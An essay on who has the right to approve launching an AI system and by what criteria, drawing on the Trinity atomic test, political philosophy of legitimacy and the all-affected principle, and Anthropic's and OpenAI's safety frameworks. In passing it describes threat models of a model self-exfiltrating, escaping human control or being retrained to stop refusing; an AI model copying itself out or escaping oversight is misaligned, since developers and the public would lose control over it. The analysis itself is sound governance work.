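# Who should decide whether to launch an AI system, and by what criteria

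## What is decided when an AI system is launched

Launching an AI system means making it available for use, whether to the developer's own staff, a group of outsiders the developer has picked, the general public, or anyone who downloads the model's parameters. Some person or body, the decider, must approve or reject each of these steps. A launch can bring large benefits, such as medical advice for people who have no doctor. It can also harm people who never use the system and had no say in launching it. A capable model may help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and some researchers fear that a later one could escape human control. The question of who should decide, and by what criteria, therefore belongs to political philosophy as much as to engineering.

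### The Trinity test

Decisions that put everyone at risk are rare, but they are older than AI. On 16 July 1945, scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. Three years earlier, one of them had asked whether such an explosion might end life on Earth. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled how the question arose. Edward Teller pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei in the air could fuse if they collided, releasing a great deal of energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton.

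Compton described his decision to the novelist Pearl Buck fourteen years after the test. According to her article, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been above roughly three in a million. The figure was slightly lower, and the work went on. Some later retellings, including Horgan's, give the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times as strict. For one person, a three-in-a-million risk is about the same as the risk from a single skydive. Across a world population of 2.3 billion, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, which is the average over all the ways the test might have turned out. AI Impacts counts only people alive at the time.

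It is hard to know how far to trust the three-in-a-million figure. Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it, but Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations. Compton also set a different standard, according to Scroll.in. He told Oppenheimer that the bombs "must never be made" without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. This standard requires proof, and a three-in-a-million chance would not obviously meet it.

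The best-known written analysis is a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment that Horgan reproduces. The three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, then compared the energy that fusion would supply with the energy that the hot air would lose. The losses were always greater, so the fire would die out. At the most dangerous temperature, however, they were only about 1.6 times the energy supplied, a margin the physicists found uncomfortably small given how much they did not know. They were reassured that no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that far. They judged ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

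The people who decided to go ahead with the test in July 1945 relied on earlier calculations, including Bethe's, because this report was not written until a year later. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), mistakenly treats the report as available at the time. His wider point still holds, because the report shows what specialists considered unresolved even a year after the test. Physicists redid the analysis in 1951 and again in the 1970s, and the last study found that no bomb anyone could build would ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Those results confirm the physics, but they cannot justify the decision, which has to be judged by what the deciders knew when they made it.

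Very few people made the decision to test the first atomic bomb. Nautilus names Compton and Oppenheimer, who pressed ahead because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, although Germany had surrendered two months before the test. AI Impacts describes the group as a relatively small number of scientists and officials. The worry that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere reached Washington in a document, and one scientist complained that officials kept sending the question back to the scientists. The public learned of the worry only many years later, and the people at risk did not know that anyone had calculated 7,000 expected deaths.

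Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI described the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The wording is close to that of the 1946 report, but the grounds were weaker. Konopinski and his colleagues had a theory they could use to derive a margin of safety, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, according to AI Impacts. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students want developers to attempt the calculation anyway, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

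AI launches also come in long series. Suppose a decider tolerates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from each new model, and the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe across 35 launches is then 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. Häggström concludes that a risk limit that looks tolerable for one model may be intolerable as a policy, especially when rival companies each apply it to their own models. Whoever approves a launch should know whether they are approving a single launch or a policy for many.

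### The forms a launch takes

A developer can launch a system in four main ways, which differ most in how much of the launch the developer can later reverse.

| Form | Who can use the system | What the developer can withdraw | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and software | All access, at once | Code, research and newer models made with its help; any stolen or escaped copy |
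| Selected users | Chosen testers or customers | Access, account by account | Whatever those users learned or built |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Access for everyone, at a cost to those who rely on it | Outputs in circulation; rival models trained on them |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing | Every copy and every altered version |

The main difference is between the last row, publishing the weights, and the other forms of launch. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. In the other forms, they normally stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the system off. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, or train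 it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model later will not remove those copies.

Ending access to a system also does not undo its effects. A system that was public for a week may have taught someone something they will not forget. Withdrawal gets harder with time, as businesses and schools come to depend on the system and switching it off would itself cause harm. A decider who relies on being able to withdraw a system should check whether the damage it might do could also be reversed.

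Whether to hold a system back depends partly on the marginal risk of launching it, which is the risk the launch adds to what would exist without it. Publishing a model may add little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download, but a great deal if nothing comparable exists. Holding a system back also deprives the people it would have helped.

The developer usually decides not only whether to launch a system but also what it will refuse to do and for whom, and can widen access in stages. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that training a model to refuse some requests is really a way of exercising power over its users, though companies usually present it as a way of controlling the model. It takes options away from users, such as getting help to make a bomb. Few people will object to that refusal, but somebody still had to decide on it,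 and on many less obvious ones.

### Why internal deployment is a decision in its own right

A developer can make a decision that puts outsiders at risk before giving any of them access to an AI system. In the Trinity nuclear test, the builders kept control of the bomb and detonated it at a remote site, but the harm that some had feared, ignition of the atmosphere, would have reached everyone alive.

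An AI system used only inside a company can also affect people outside it. According to Häggström, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous abilities, had a category for model autonomy. It covered planning, self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) and skill at AI research that might start a spiral of self-improvement. All of these dangers can arise before a public release. A model needs only computers, a network connection and permission to act, and staff have good reason to grant those because a model is much less useful for work without them.

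There are other reasons to treat internal use separately. Internal users may work without the filters that protect the public. Outside researchers and customers, who often notice faults that the developer missed, cannot examine a system they do not know exists. The model may also be used for months to write the company's software or help build its successor before anyone considers public release. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Amos Toh argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

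It is sensible to require an explicit yes or no when staff start giving a model real work and access to live systems. A developer can fairly object that it learns whether a system is safe by using it internally, so a rule demanding full proof beforehand would forbid the tests that supply the proof. That objection holds for testing in a sealed environment, but it is much weaker once the model has real work and live access.

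### Lawful, safe and acceptable

People who argue about a launch often conflate questions that require different evidence. One question is whether the launch is legal, which lawyers answer from the rules in force wherever people will use the system. Legality may offer little reassurance if legislators have not yet addressed the danger in question.

Whether a launch is safe enough depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all its safeguards, and on the risk threshold, a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm above which the decider refuses to launch. Engineers can try to estimate the residual risk. Compton's case shows how easily estimating a risk and setting a threshold can merge. His training in physics equipped him to judge whether the air would burn, but it gave him no special standing to decide that a three-in-a-million chance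 was tolerable. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for AI, so developers often rely instead on capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards or hold a model back when it shows a stated ability.

When the estimates are poor, the decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if neither can make its case. Häggström places it on developers, who he thinks should show before deployment that the risk is small. Compton also placed it on the builders by demanding a firm and reliable conclusion. But complete proof of safety may be impossible. Konopinski and his colleagues asked for more research even though the physics they worked with was well understood.

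Whether a launch is acceptable is an ethical question that depends on more than the probability of harm. It also depends on who bears the risk, who gains from it, and whether the people at risk were asked. Häggström imagines a taxi driver at an opening drawbridge who offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver gave them the choice. Häggström doubts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked permission from more than a handful of the eight billion people whom he thought the release of GPT-5 might endanger.

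The answers about safety, legality and ethics can differ in any combination. A coding assistant may break no law and fall below its developer's risk threshold, but launching it still needs an ethical justification if most of the remaining risk falls on patients in hospitals with old software, who will never use the assistant and have never heard of it. A translation tool whose developer forgot a compulsory filing is safe and probably ethically acceptable, but unlawful.

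### What the power is for, how it is used and who holds it

Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and launching an AI system can shape all three. He argues that weighing benefits against harms is not enough to justify such power. Suppose that one person governs three others and governs them well. If no procedure binds her, nothing protects them if she starts to govern badly. And if they cannot hold her to account or influence what she does, they are not her equals, even if her decisions are kind.

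Lazar asks what power is used for, how its holder exercises it, and who holds it. The "what" question concerns ends. The "how" question concerns procedural legitimacy, meaning rules that limit the powerful and give the people under them some means of enforcing those limits. The "who" question concerns authority, the right to hold the power at all, which Lazar thinks must come from the community subject to it, through democratic procedures. Many philosophers call this authority "legitimacy". In the broad sense, legitimacy covers both "how" and "who". Power is legitimate in this sense when the right body holds it and exercises it by the right procedure, even if some of its decisions are wrong.

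His own example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable to him and its procedure impeccable, but it lacks authority to govern because its power rests on Facebook's unilateral decision to create it. The same can happen with a launch. A developer might appoint an independent panel, publish the panel's rules and let it veto new models. After examining a system that reads medical scans and hearing objections, the panel might approve it on sensible conditions. The purpose would be good and the procedure sound, but the panel would be deciding on the patients' behalf only because the developer chose to let it. An elected parliament that voted by the proper procedure to publish a dangerous model would do well on "how" and "who" but fail on "what".

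Lazar allows that in a grave emergency, unaccountable power may be the only means to an end that matters enough, and a defender of Compton would say the war was such an emergency. But Lazar expects such cases to be rare, and he thinks a decider who could reasonably meet the objections is not justified in overriding them. He also concedes that the "how" and "who" questions are already settled when people act within a domain that is properly theirs alone. The developer's best reply is that launching the model falls within its own domain, because it built the model and owns it. This is plausible for a low-risk product that only willing customers use. It becomes less plausible as more of the risk falls on people who have not agreed to it, and it fails entirely for a danger like the one at Trinity.

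At the end of 2026, developers mostly decide whether to launch an AI system. Lazar wrote in 2024 that AI companies invariably settled questions of safety unilaterally and without transparency. Leading developers now publish procedures for these decisions, but they generally still make the final decision themselves. Governments have partial powers. Depending on the country, they may demand information or tests, fine a developer, or order a system off the market, while other commitments remain voluntary. Officials can see a public release far more easily than internal use, and once a developer has published a model's weights, an order can do little to stop people from using it.

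## Who has the right to decide

Developers make most launch decisions today, but that does not give them the right to do so. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask who may rightfully control computer systems that make decisions about people. They warn against confusing that right with qualities such as expertise, accuracy and fairness, which a decision-maker can have without being entitled to decide. Public trust does not prove entitlement either, since people trusted Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. For AI launches, the main candidates are the developer, the state, experts, and everyone whose life the launch affects.

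An imaginary case makes their claims easier to compare. A Californian company has built a model that writes software and plans to sell access worldwide. It expects 500 million users, 100 million of them in the United States. The model will help small firms and overworked hospital technicians. It may also help criminals break into hospital computers, even in places where few people use the model.

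### The developer's claim

The company can argue that it made the model with its own money, and that people may normally sell what they make. Most products reach the market on this basis. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a firm needs no new permission for powers the law already gives it, such as hiring and firing staff. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) report a related argument from the political philosopher Anna Stilz that corporations, churches and universities can govern themselves legitimately without being democracies.

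Ownership, however, has never included a right to endanger other people. Even Robert Nozick, who wrote one of the best-known defences of private property in modern philosophy, observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that owning a knife does not entitle anyone to leave it in someone else's chest. Ownership gives the company a much better claim to refuse a launch than to approve one. Normally, nobody may force it to sell a model it thinks is too dangerous, but if it wants to sell, the hospital patients also have a claim.

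The company also knows the model better than anyone. Its staff ran the tests and saw the failures, so they may notice a danger months before an outsider could. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts this as a reason for developers to hold back dangerous models, but denies that it entitles them to control how other organisations use the models they release. A developer does not know the contracts, local laws and approval procedures of each hospital that uses its model, and it will not bear all the consequences when something goes wrong there. Wang calls such control "authority without consequence" and would leave the final decision on each important action to the organisation that takes it.

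Wang writes from a private company and recommends a particular control scheme, so the conclusion deserves some caution. The principle that authority belongs with those who bear the consequences also goes further than Wang takes it, since it gives a claim to a hospital's patients as well as to the hospital. And a government could require an AI company to hand over its test results, so that knowing the most would give the company a duty to report but not the final say.

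Having to pay for harm gives a company good reason to avoid harms it can afford, but too little reason to avoid much larger ones. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and expects to earn $10 billion from a launch that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and the launch still looks like an excellent investment. Economists call a firm in this position "judgment-proof". Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but it could not compensate people who were killed, and no insurer could cover a loss of that size.

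### Experts and the limits of knowing better

An independent panel of experts would have less reason than the company to care about profit, and it would understand the test results better than most voters. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund divides the argument for expert rule into three steps: some political questions have better and worse answers, some people know those answers better than others do, and those people should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps but denies that the third follows, and he calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor, for example, may know which treatment a patient needs and still have no right to force it on her.

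Estlund thinks anyone who claims authority over others must be able to justify it from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people can agree that experts exist and still disagree about who they are. A panel of AI researchers who expect a catastrophe would probably reject the Californian model, while a panel who consider such fears science fiction would probably approve it, so the choice of panel would largely determine the decision. Estlund adds that a group chosen for its education may share biases that nobody has yet identified. Many AI researchers have also worked for the companies whose models they would judge.

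Skilled and well-meaning people can go wrong in more ordinary ways. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's work on HIV in Botswana, where about $100 million helped to sharply reduce AIDS deaths. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and deaths in childbirth spiked. Some critics blame the AIDS programme's high salaries, which they say drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The cause is open to dispute, but the people of Botswana were well placed to notice that their local clinics were losing staff, and they had little opportunity to influence the programme.

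The best reply on behalf of competence comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan. *Against Democracy* (2016) accepts Estlund's point that expertise does not give anyone authority, but argues that incompetence can take it away. Brennan compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignores the evidence or cannot follow it, the defendant has a legitimate complaint, even if the court appointed the jury properly and the verdict happens to be right. He is owed a competent decision because the verdict can ruin his life and he cannot opt out of it. The patients in the Californian case could make the same complaint about a referendum in which most voters had no idea what the model did.

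Brennan's argument is convincing as a case for holding every decider, including the company and the legislature, to a minimum standard, but less convincing as a case for expert rule. When a jury is confused by forensic evidence, courts have scientists testify, but the jury still decides the verdict. Expert rule would also require somebody to certify who was competent, which brings back Estlund's problem of choosing the experts. Finally, being good at estimating a risk does not give someone the right to say how much risk other people should bear, as Arthur Compton's three-in-a-million limit for the Trinity test showed.

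Two researchers at McGill University, writing in Stuff in 2026, propose that the public set the moral standards for AI and an independent regulator apply them, with the power to refuse a launch as it might refuse a new drug or a nuclear reactor. They quote Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said that people who think computer scientists like him should handle AI "are mistaken". They admit that the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because AI changes faster than a drug trial can run and covers too many technologies for a single licence, but they argue that a regulator could still rule on particular decisions, such as whether to release a powerful new model. That seems right for a launch, which has a date and a product, but it is harder to apply to a model that the company alters every week.

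### The state and the reasons it may use

Unlike the company or a panel, an elected government can claim that the people it governs chose it and can remove it. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, call a body with this kind of authorisation a "democratic agent". Voters may give this authorisation directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body may delegate it, as when member governments appoint the European Commission. An AI regulator set up by a parliament would have delegated authority.

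AI companies have neither kind of authority, according to Erman and Furendal. Their influence comes from their knowledge and market position. A company can still act as an "agent of democracy" by publishing its test results and opening its decisions to scrutiny, which strengthens democratic values. It would still not be a democratic agent, because nobody has authorised it to decide on the public's behalf.

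The state can also force a company that disagrees to comply with its decision. But its officials often know less than the company's engineers, and a government that sees AI as a race with rival countries may want a dangerous model as much as any investor does. Many governments were never freely elected. Even a democratic state does not authorise a launch by failing to forbid it. If no legislator considered whether models should be able to attack hospitals, we can't infer from the absence of a law what voters wanted.

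Someone with the authority to decide can still decide for unacceptable reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a state could rightfully coerce citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality. He answered that on the most basic political questions, officials should rely on reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept whatever their faith or philosophy. He called this standard public reason. Under it, officials may appeal to shared values, such as safety and equal opportunity, and to common sense or uncontroversial science, but they may not base their case on a doctrine that only some citizens hold.

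A minister might approve the Californian model because tests show that it gives attackers little information they could not find elsewhere, while it will help repair thousands of insecure hospital systems. A citizen may think the minister has misread the tests, but she can examine this reason and might come to accept it. She has no such common ground with a minister who approves the model because intelligent machines are the next stage of evolution, or with one who bans it because God forbids imitations of the human mind. The company's need to please its investors also fails as a justification, because the patients cannot reasonably be expected to accept being put in danger for somebody else's profit.

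Rawls meant this requirement for judges, legislators and other public officials, and left private associations free to reason in their own way. There is a good case for extending it to a developer that in effect sets a level of risk for the public. The developer would then have to publish its reasons, since people cannot accept an argument they have never seen. It could still withhold details that would show someone how to carry out an attack.

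Public reason will not settle every case. Researchers disagree about the risks of the most advanced models, so there is little uncontroversial science to appeal to, and a decider could give acceptable reasons either for launching or for waiting. On automated decision systems, Stone and Mittelstadt similarly think public reason has a role but will leave many questions open. Public reason limits the reasons a decider may give for a decision, but it does not establish who should decide.

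### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

A government answers to its own voters, who may not be the right people for it to answer to. Political philosophers have two main principles for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone subject to the decision-maker's rules or coercion.

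The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains why the choice between the two principles once mattered less. He imagines Japan shortly before American warships arrived in 1853, assuming for simplicity that what its rulers did neither bound nor affected anyone abroad. Under either principle, the people with a right to decide would have been the inhabitants of Japan. Location was a good guide to who had frequent, deep and wide-ranging dealings with one another, so it made sense to define electorates by territory. Goodin argues that location has since become a poor guide, because governments and companies can strongly affect people on the other side of the world.

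The Californian launch shows that the principles can now give a say to very different groups. If the decision-maker is the US government, the all-subjected principle gives a say to the people bound by American law, mainly the country's roughly 340 million residents. If the decision-maker is the company, the same principle arguably gives a say to its 500 million users, who must follow its terms and whose requests the model may refuse. The all-affected principle gives a say to anyone who might need a hospital, about eight billion people, of whom roughly 4 per cent are American. A retired teacher in Ohio who never uses the model belongs to the first and third groups. A programmer in Berlin who uses it every day belongs to the second and third, and a patient in Nairobi who has never heard of it belongs only to the third.

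The all-subjected principle can also reach beyond a country's borders. Goodin points out that states claim the right to punish foreigners for counterfeiting their currency or plotting terrorism, wherever the crime takes place. If the US government approved the launch but made it a crime for anyone in the world to pass the model to certain countries, the principle would support giving foreigners a vote on that rule. It would still not give them a vote on whether to launch a model that might shut down their hospitals, because a cyberattack would harm them without imposing a rule on them.

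That is a serious weakness when most of the danger from a launch comes from its effects and very little from commands. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one, arguing that the narrower principle has serious difficulties and needs the wider one to supplement it. The wider principle is clearly more relevant to the patient in Nairobi.

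The all-affected principle is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly whom a decision affects until they know what the decision is, and that depends on who takes part. Goodin's solution, which he first proposed in 2007, is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, accepts this as the only coherent version but objects that it can no longer draw boundaries between electorates, which was its purpose. "Everyone" would be an absurd answer for a tutoring program in a single school, but it is plausible for a launch that could endanger the whole world, so the objection has less force there.

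It is also hard to decide how much of a say each person should get. If people get a vote because their interests are affected, those with more at stake seem to deserve more votes. Goodin defends equal votes by arguing that a parliament decides so many things that people's stakes roughly even out. He admits that this defence may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A world authority that voted only on AI launches would be such a body, and patients in poorly defended hospitals would have more at stake in many of its decisions than most other voters. Weighting votes by stake would be fairer in principle, but it would give people an incentive to exaggerate their stakes.

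Stilz objects that outsiders' votes can damage self-government, because a community would have to share its decisions with people who do not hold its values. She also doubts that a vote protects people well, since a small minority can lose every time. The philosopher Laura Valentini, whose work Fung and Gray also discuss, thinks that being affected does not in itself entitle anyone to decide. She lived in Britain as a foreigner during the Brexit referendum and believes she should have had some influence over the result because she helped to sustain the country's shared institutions. By analogy, authors whose books the company used to train its model might have a claim, while the patient in Nairobi would have none, which seems wrong when she could die as a result of the decision.

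People can also have influence without a vote. They might have a right to speak before the decision, or the decider might have a duty to examine how it would affect them. The political theorist Terry Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, distinguishes sharing power from asking the powerful to be considerate. If the company studies the risk to Nairobi's hospitals and launches anyway, it has considered the patients' interests without giving them any power.

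### The case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that much of the popular demand to involve more people directly in more decisions about developing and using AI is misguided. He thinks AI creates no special need for democratic approval, because when it helps to coerce people, it usually does so within institutions, such as courts, that already have to justify their power and have ways to do so. In his view, extra participation would take time that poorer people can least spare and would often duplicate those institutions' work, and an inattentive public could overlook important moral problems. He also argues that participation is the wrong remedy for many of the injustices that lead people to demand it.

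Stone and Mittelstadt answer the first of these objections. They argue that a new kind of power over someone else needs justification, even if coercion does not increase overall. Their example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. When American courts began using it to help decide whom to hold before trial, its maker gained influence over those people's liberty, though nobody had given it that authority. The Californian company would gain a similar kind of power over patients with whom it had no previous relationship. Taken strictly, the argument would cover almost any new product, since a new car model also creates risks for strangers. It needs a threshold, and the size and reach of the possible harm would be a sensible one.

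Himmelreich's objection about the time required is stronger. If every person on Earth spent ten minutes studying and voting on a single launch, it would take about 1.3 billion hours, or some 670,000 years of full-time work, and developers make many launches. The obvious solution is to have representatives decide, either elected by voters or chosen by lottery for a citizens' assembly. His charge of duplication is fair for a medical scanner that a health regulator already examines, but weaker for a general-purpose model if no public body is responsible for approving it.

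Himmelreich is also right that giving people a say is sometimes a poor substitute for giving them a right. Fung and Gray report a similar argument from Joseph Carens, a philosopher of immigration, who thinks the content of a country's immigration policy matters more than who takes part in adopting it. A patient injured by a cyberattack needs compensation and a safer hospital more than an invitation to a consultation. Himmelreich proposes making the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic. That would still take the final decision on a dangerous launch away from the company, so his argument is a much stronger objection to mass participation than to public control.

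### Whether to build it at all

By the time a company decides whether to launch a model, it has already spent years and perhaps billions of dollars building it. In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask what entitles a few companies to pursue a technology as disruptive as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any mental task at least as well as the median human. They write that "a few people at very few companies" are making a choice that will profoundly affect everyone, and they call this plainly undemocratic. They consider safeguards necessary, but think the public should also decide the more basic question of whether it wants anyone to build AGI at all.

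Lazar and Pascal welcome public consultation by the companies but say that it is different from control, because whoever invites the suggestions also decides which subjects are open to them. They also don't think a well-meaning board of directors can represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They argue that investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will set its agenda whatever its legal structure, and they cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he was back within days. If the public did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a strong publicly funded programme alongside the private ones.

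Their deeper worry is that even a safe and obedient AGI could end democracy. If it governed better than people do, voters and officials would have good reasons to hand over one task after another, until the system was choosing society's priorities as well as carrying them out. They say human supervision would not prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people who rely on a machine fail to step in at critical moments. That is too sweeping, since pilots sometimes take over from an autopilot in time, but the research is still a good reason to doubt a launch plan whose main safeguard is an official who could, in theory, overrule the system.

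A harder objection is that democracies do not usually vote on inventions before anyone makes them. Nobody held a referendum on the printing press or the internet, and a rule that required one would have delayed many benefits. Lazar and Pascal can answer that AGI differs because its builders openly intend to transform society and said they expected to succeed within two to five years. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can hold back a technology if they choose. The comparison is weak, because AGI promises far more profit and military advantage than human cloning did. There is also no obvious moment to hold the vote, since each model is only somewhat more capable than the last.

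Even so, their argument shows that a launch decision cannot settle whether the country should be trying to build machines that could replace its own officials. A regulator that examines the Californian model can ask whether it is safe enough to sell, but it has no mandate to decide that broader question. If legislators never take it up, regulators will in effect decide it by approving one model after another.

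### Nobody represents everyone at risk

Suppose Americans did vote, and chose to go ahead. Fung and Gray discuss a similar problem from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet. Some countries gain, while others suffer worse storms. Even if the United States were well governed and its people fully supported the billionaire, the harmed countries would have no democratic means of objecting. In the novel, they respond by sending spies, and one sends soldiers.

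No existing institution fills this gap for AI. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people, and many of the governments that vote there do not represent their citizens. The Assembly's resolutions are also generally not binding. The UN created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, but it is a forum for discussion and cannot stop a company in California from launching a model. Foreign governments can keep the model out of their own markets, which protects their citizens as users but does not protect their hospitals from criminals who use the model in a country where it is on sale.

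Goodin proposes a higher level of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected or bound by a cross-border decision could vote for representatives. Local matters would stay local, so a school could still choose its own tutoring program. The plan is weak on how to create such a government. According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Melissa Williams objects that we can use the all-affected principle to recognize when a decision lacks legitimacy, but not to work out how to build an institution with the power to make binding decisions. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) likewise treats how legitimate governance should come about as a separate question from who should have a say in it.

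More modestly, states could delegate a specific task by treaty. In their article on tech companies, Erman and Furendal point to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with the laws of war. States could give a future organisation a similar mandate to examine launches that might cause harm across borders, and perhaps to refuse them. The organisation would get its authority from governments, so it would have their faults too, and it would need the consent of the few countries where the most powerful models are built. People not yet born would have no vote under any of these schemes, although an irreversible disaster would also affect them.

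Until such a body exists, an elected government that consults independent experts and examines the effects on foreigners has the best claim to approve a dangerous launch. The developer keeps its right to refuse one. The patient in Nairobi would be right to find this unsatisfactory, because her safety would still depend on the goodwill of representatives she can't vote for.

| Candidate | What it offers | What it lacks | What it would need |
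|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The closest knowledge of the model, and the ability to hold it back at once | Authority from the people at risk, and enough money to pay for a very large disaster | Approval from a body that answers to the public, and a duty to share its evidence |
| State | Authority from its voters, and the power to enforce a decision | Technical knowledge, and any mandate from people abroad | Its own specialists, published reasons, and agreements with other states |
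| Experts | Skill at estimating risks and spotting errors | A right to say how much risk others should bear, and an agreed way of choosing who sits on the panel | Appointment by an accountable body, disclosure of their interests, and a clearly limited question |
| Everyone affected | The strongest stake in the result, and knowledge of local conditions | An institution that represents them, and the time and information to judge each launch | Representatives with binding power and independent advice |

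## When the developer decides

Developers have a poor claim to approve dangerous launches, but the largest AI companies do so under published rules called frontier safety frameworks. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks cover catastrophic dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and mostly leave everyday harms to other procedures.

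### The chain of approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the company's rules for these decisions. The process centres on the Risk Report, an assessment the company publishes every three to six months. In-house specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticisms then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or launch. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

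After deciding, the two officers send their decision and the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The board and the Trust don't normally have to approve the decision, but both must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little risk beyond that of models other companies already have. This sensibly puts the toughest check on the most convenient argument, although the two officers will presumably be the first to judge how heavily they relied on it.

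According to Anthropic's page of policy updates, in April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Under the original plan, the Trust would eventually elect most of the board. That is a serious power, but it would probably take too long to use against a launch planned for next week.

Risk Reports do not accompany every launch, which leaves a gap in the chain. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Staff could therefore use the model for real work for a month before outsiders read anything about those risks. Anthropic has an internal check at this stage, and its *Risk Report*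 (2026) for August includes a section on it.

At OpenAI, the chief executive has had the final word from the start. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders describes how staff discussed the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework while he worked there. The draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was at the "Critical" level, the highest risk level. A senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to deploy one. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed to releasing no model at the two highest levels unless it first reduced the risk. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive could still override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that advises on these decisions. He also notes that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time could have stopped a dismissed member of that panel from discussing a dispute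 publicly. OpenAI has since moved away from those agreements under pressure.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, has the same basic structure. Staff report on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review what the leadership has done, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI revised the framework again in 2026, so anyone judging a particular launch should check the version in force on that day.

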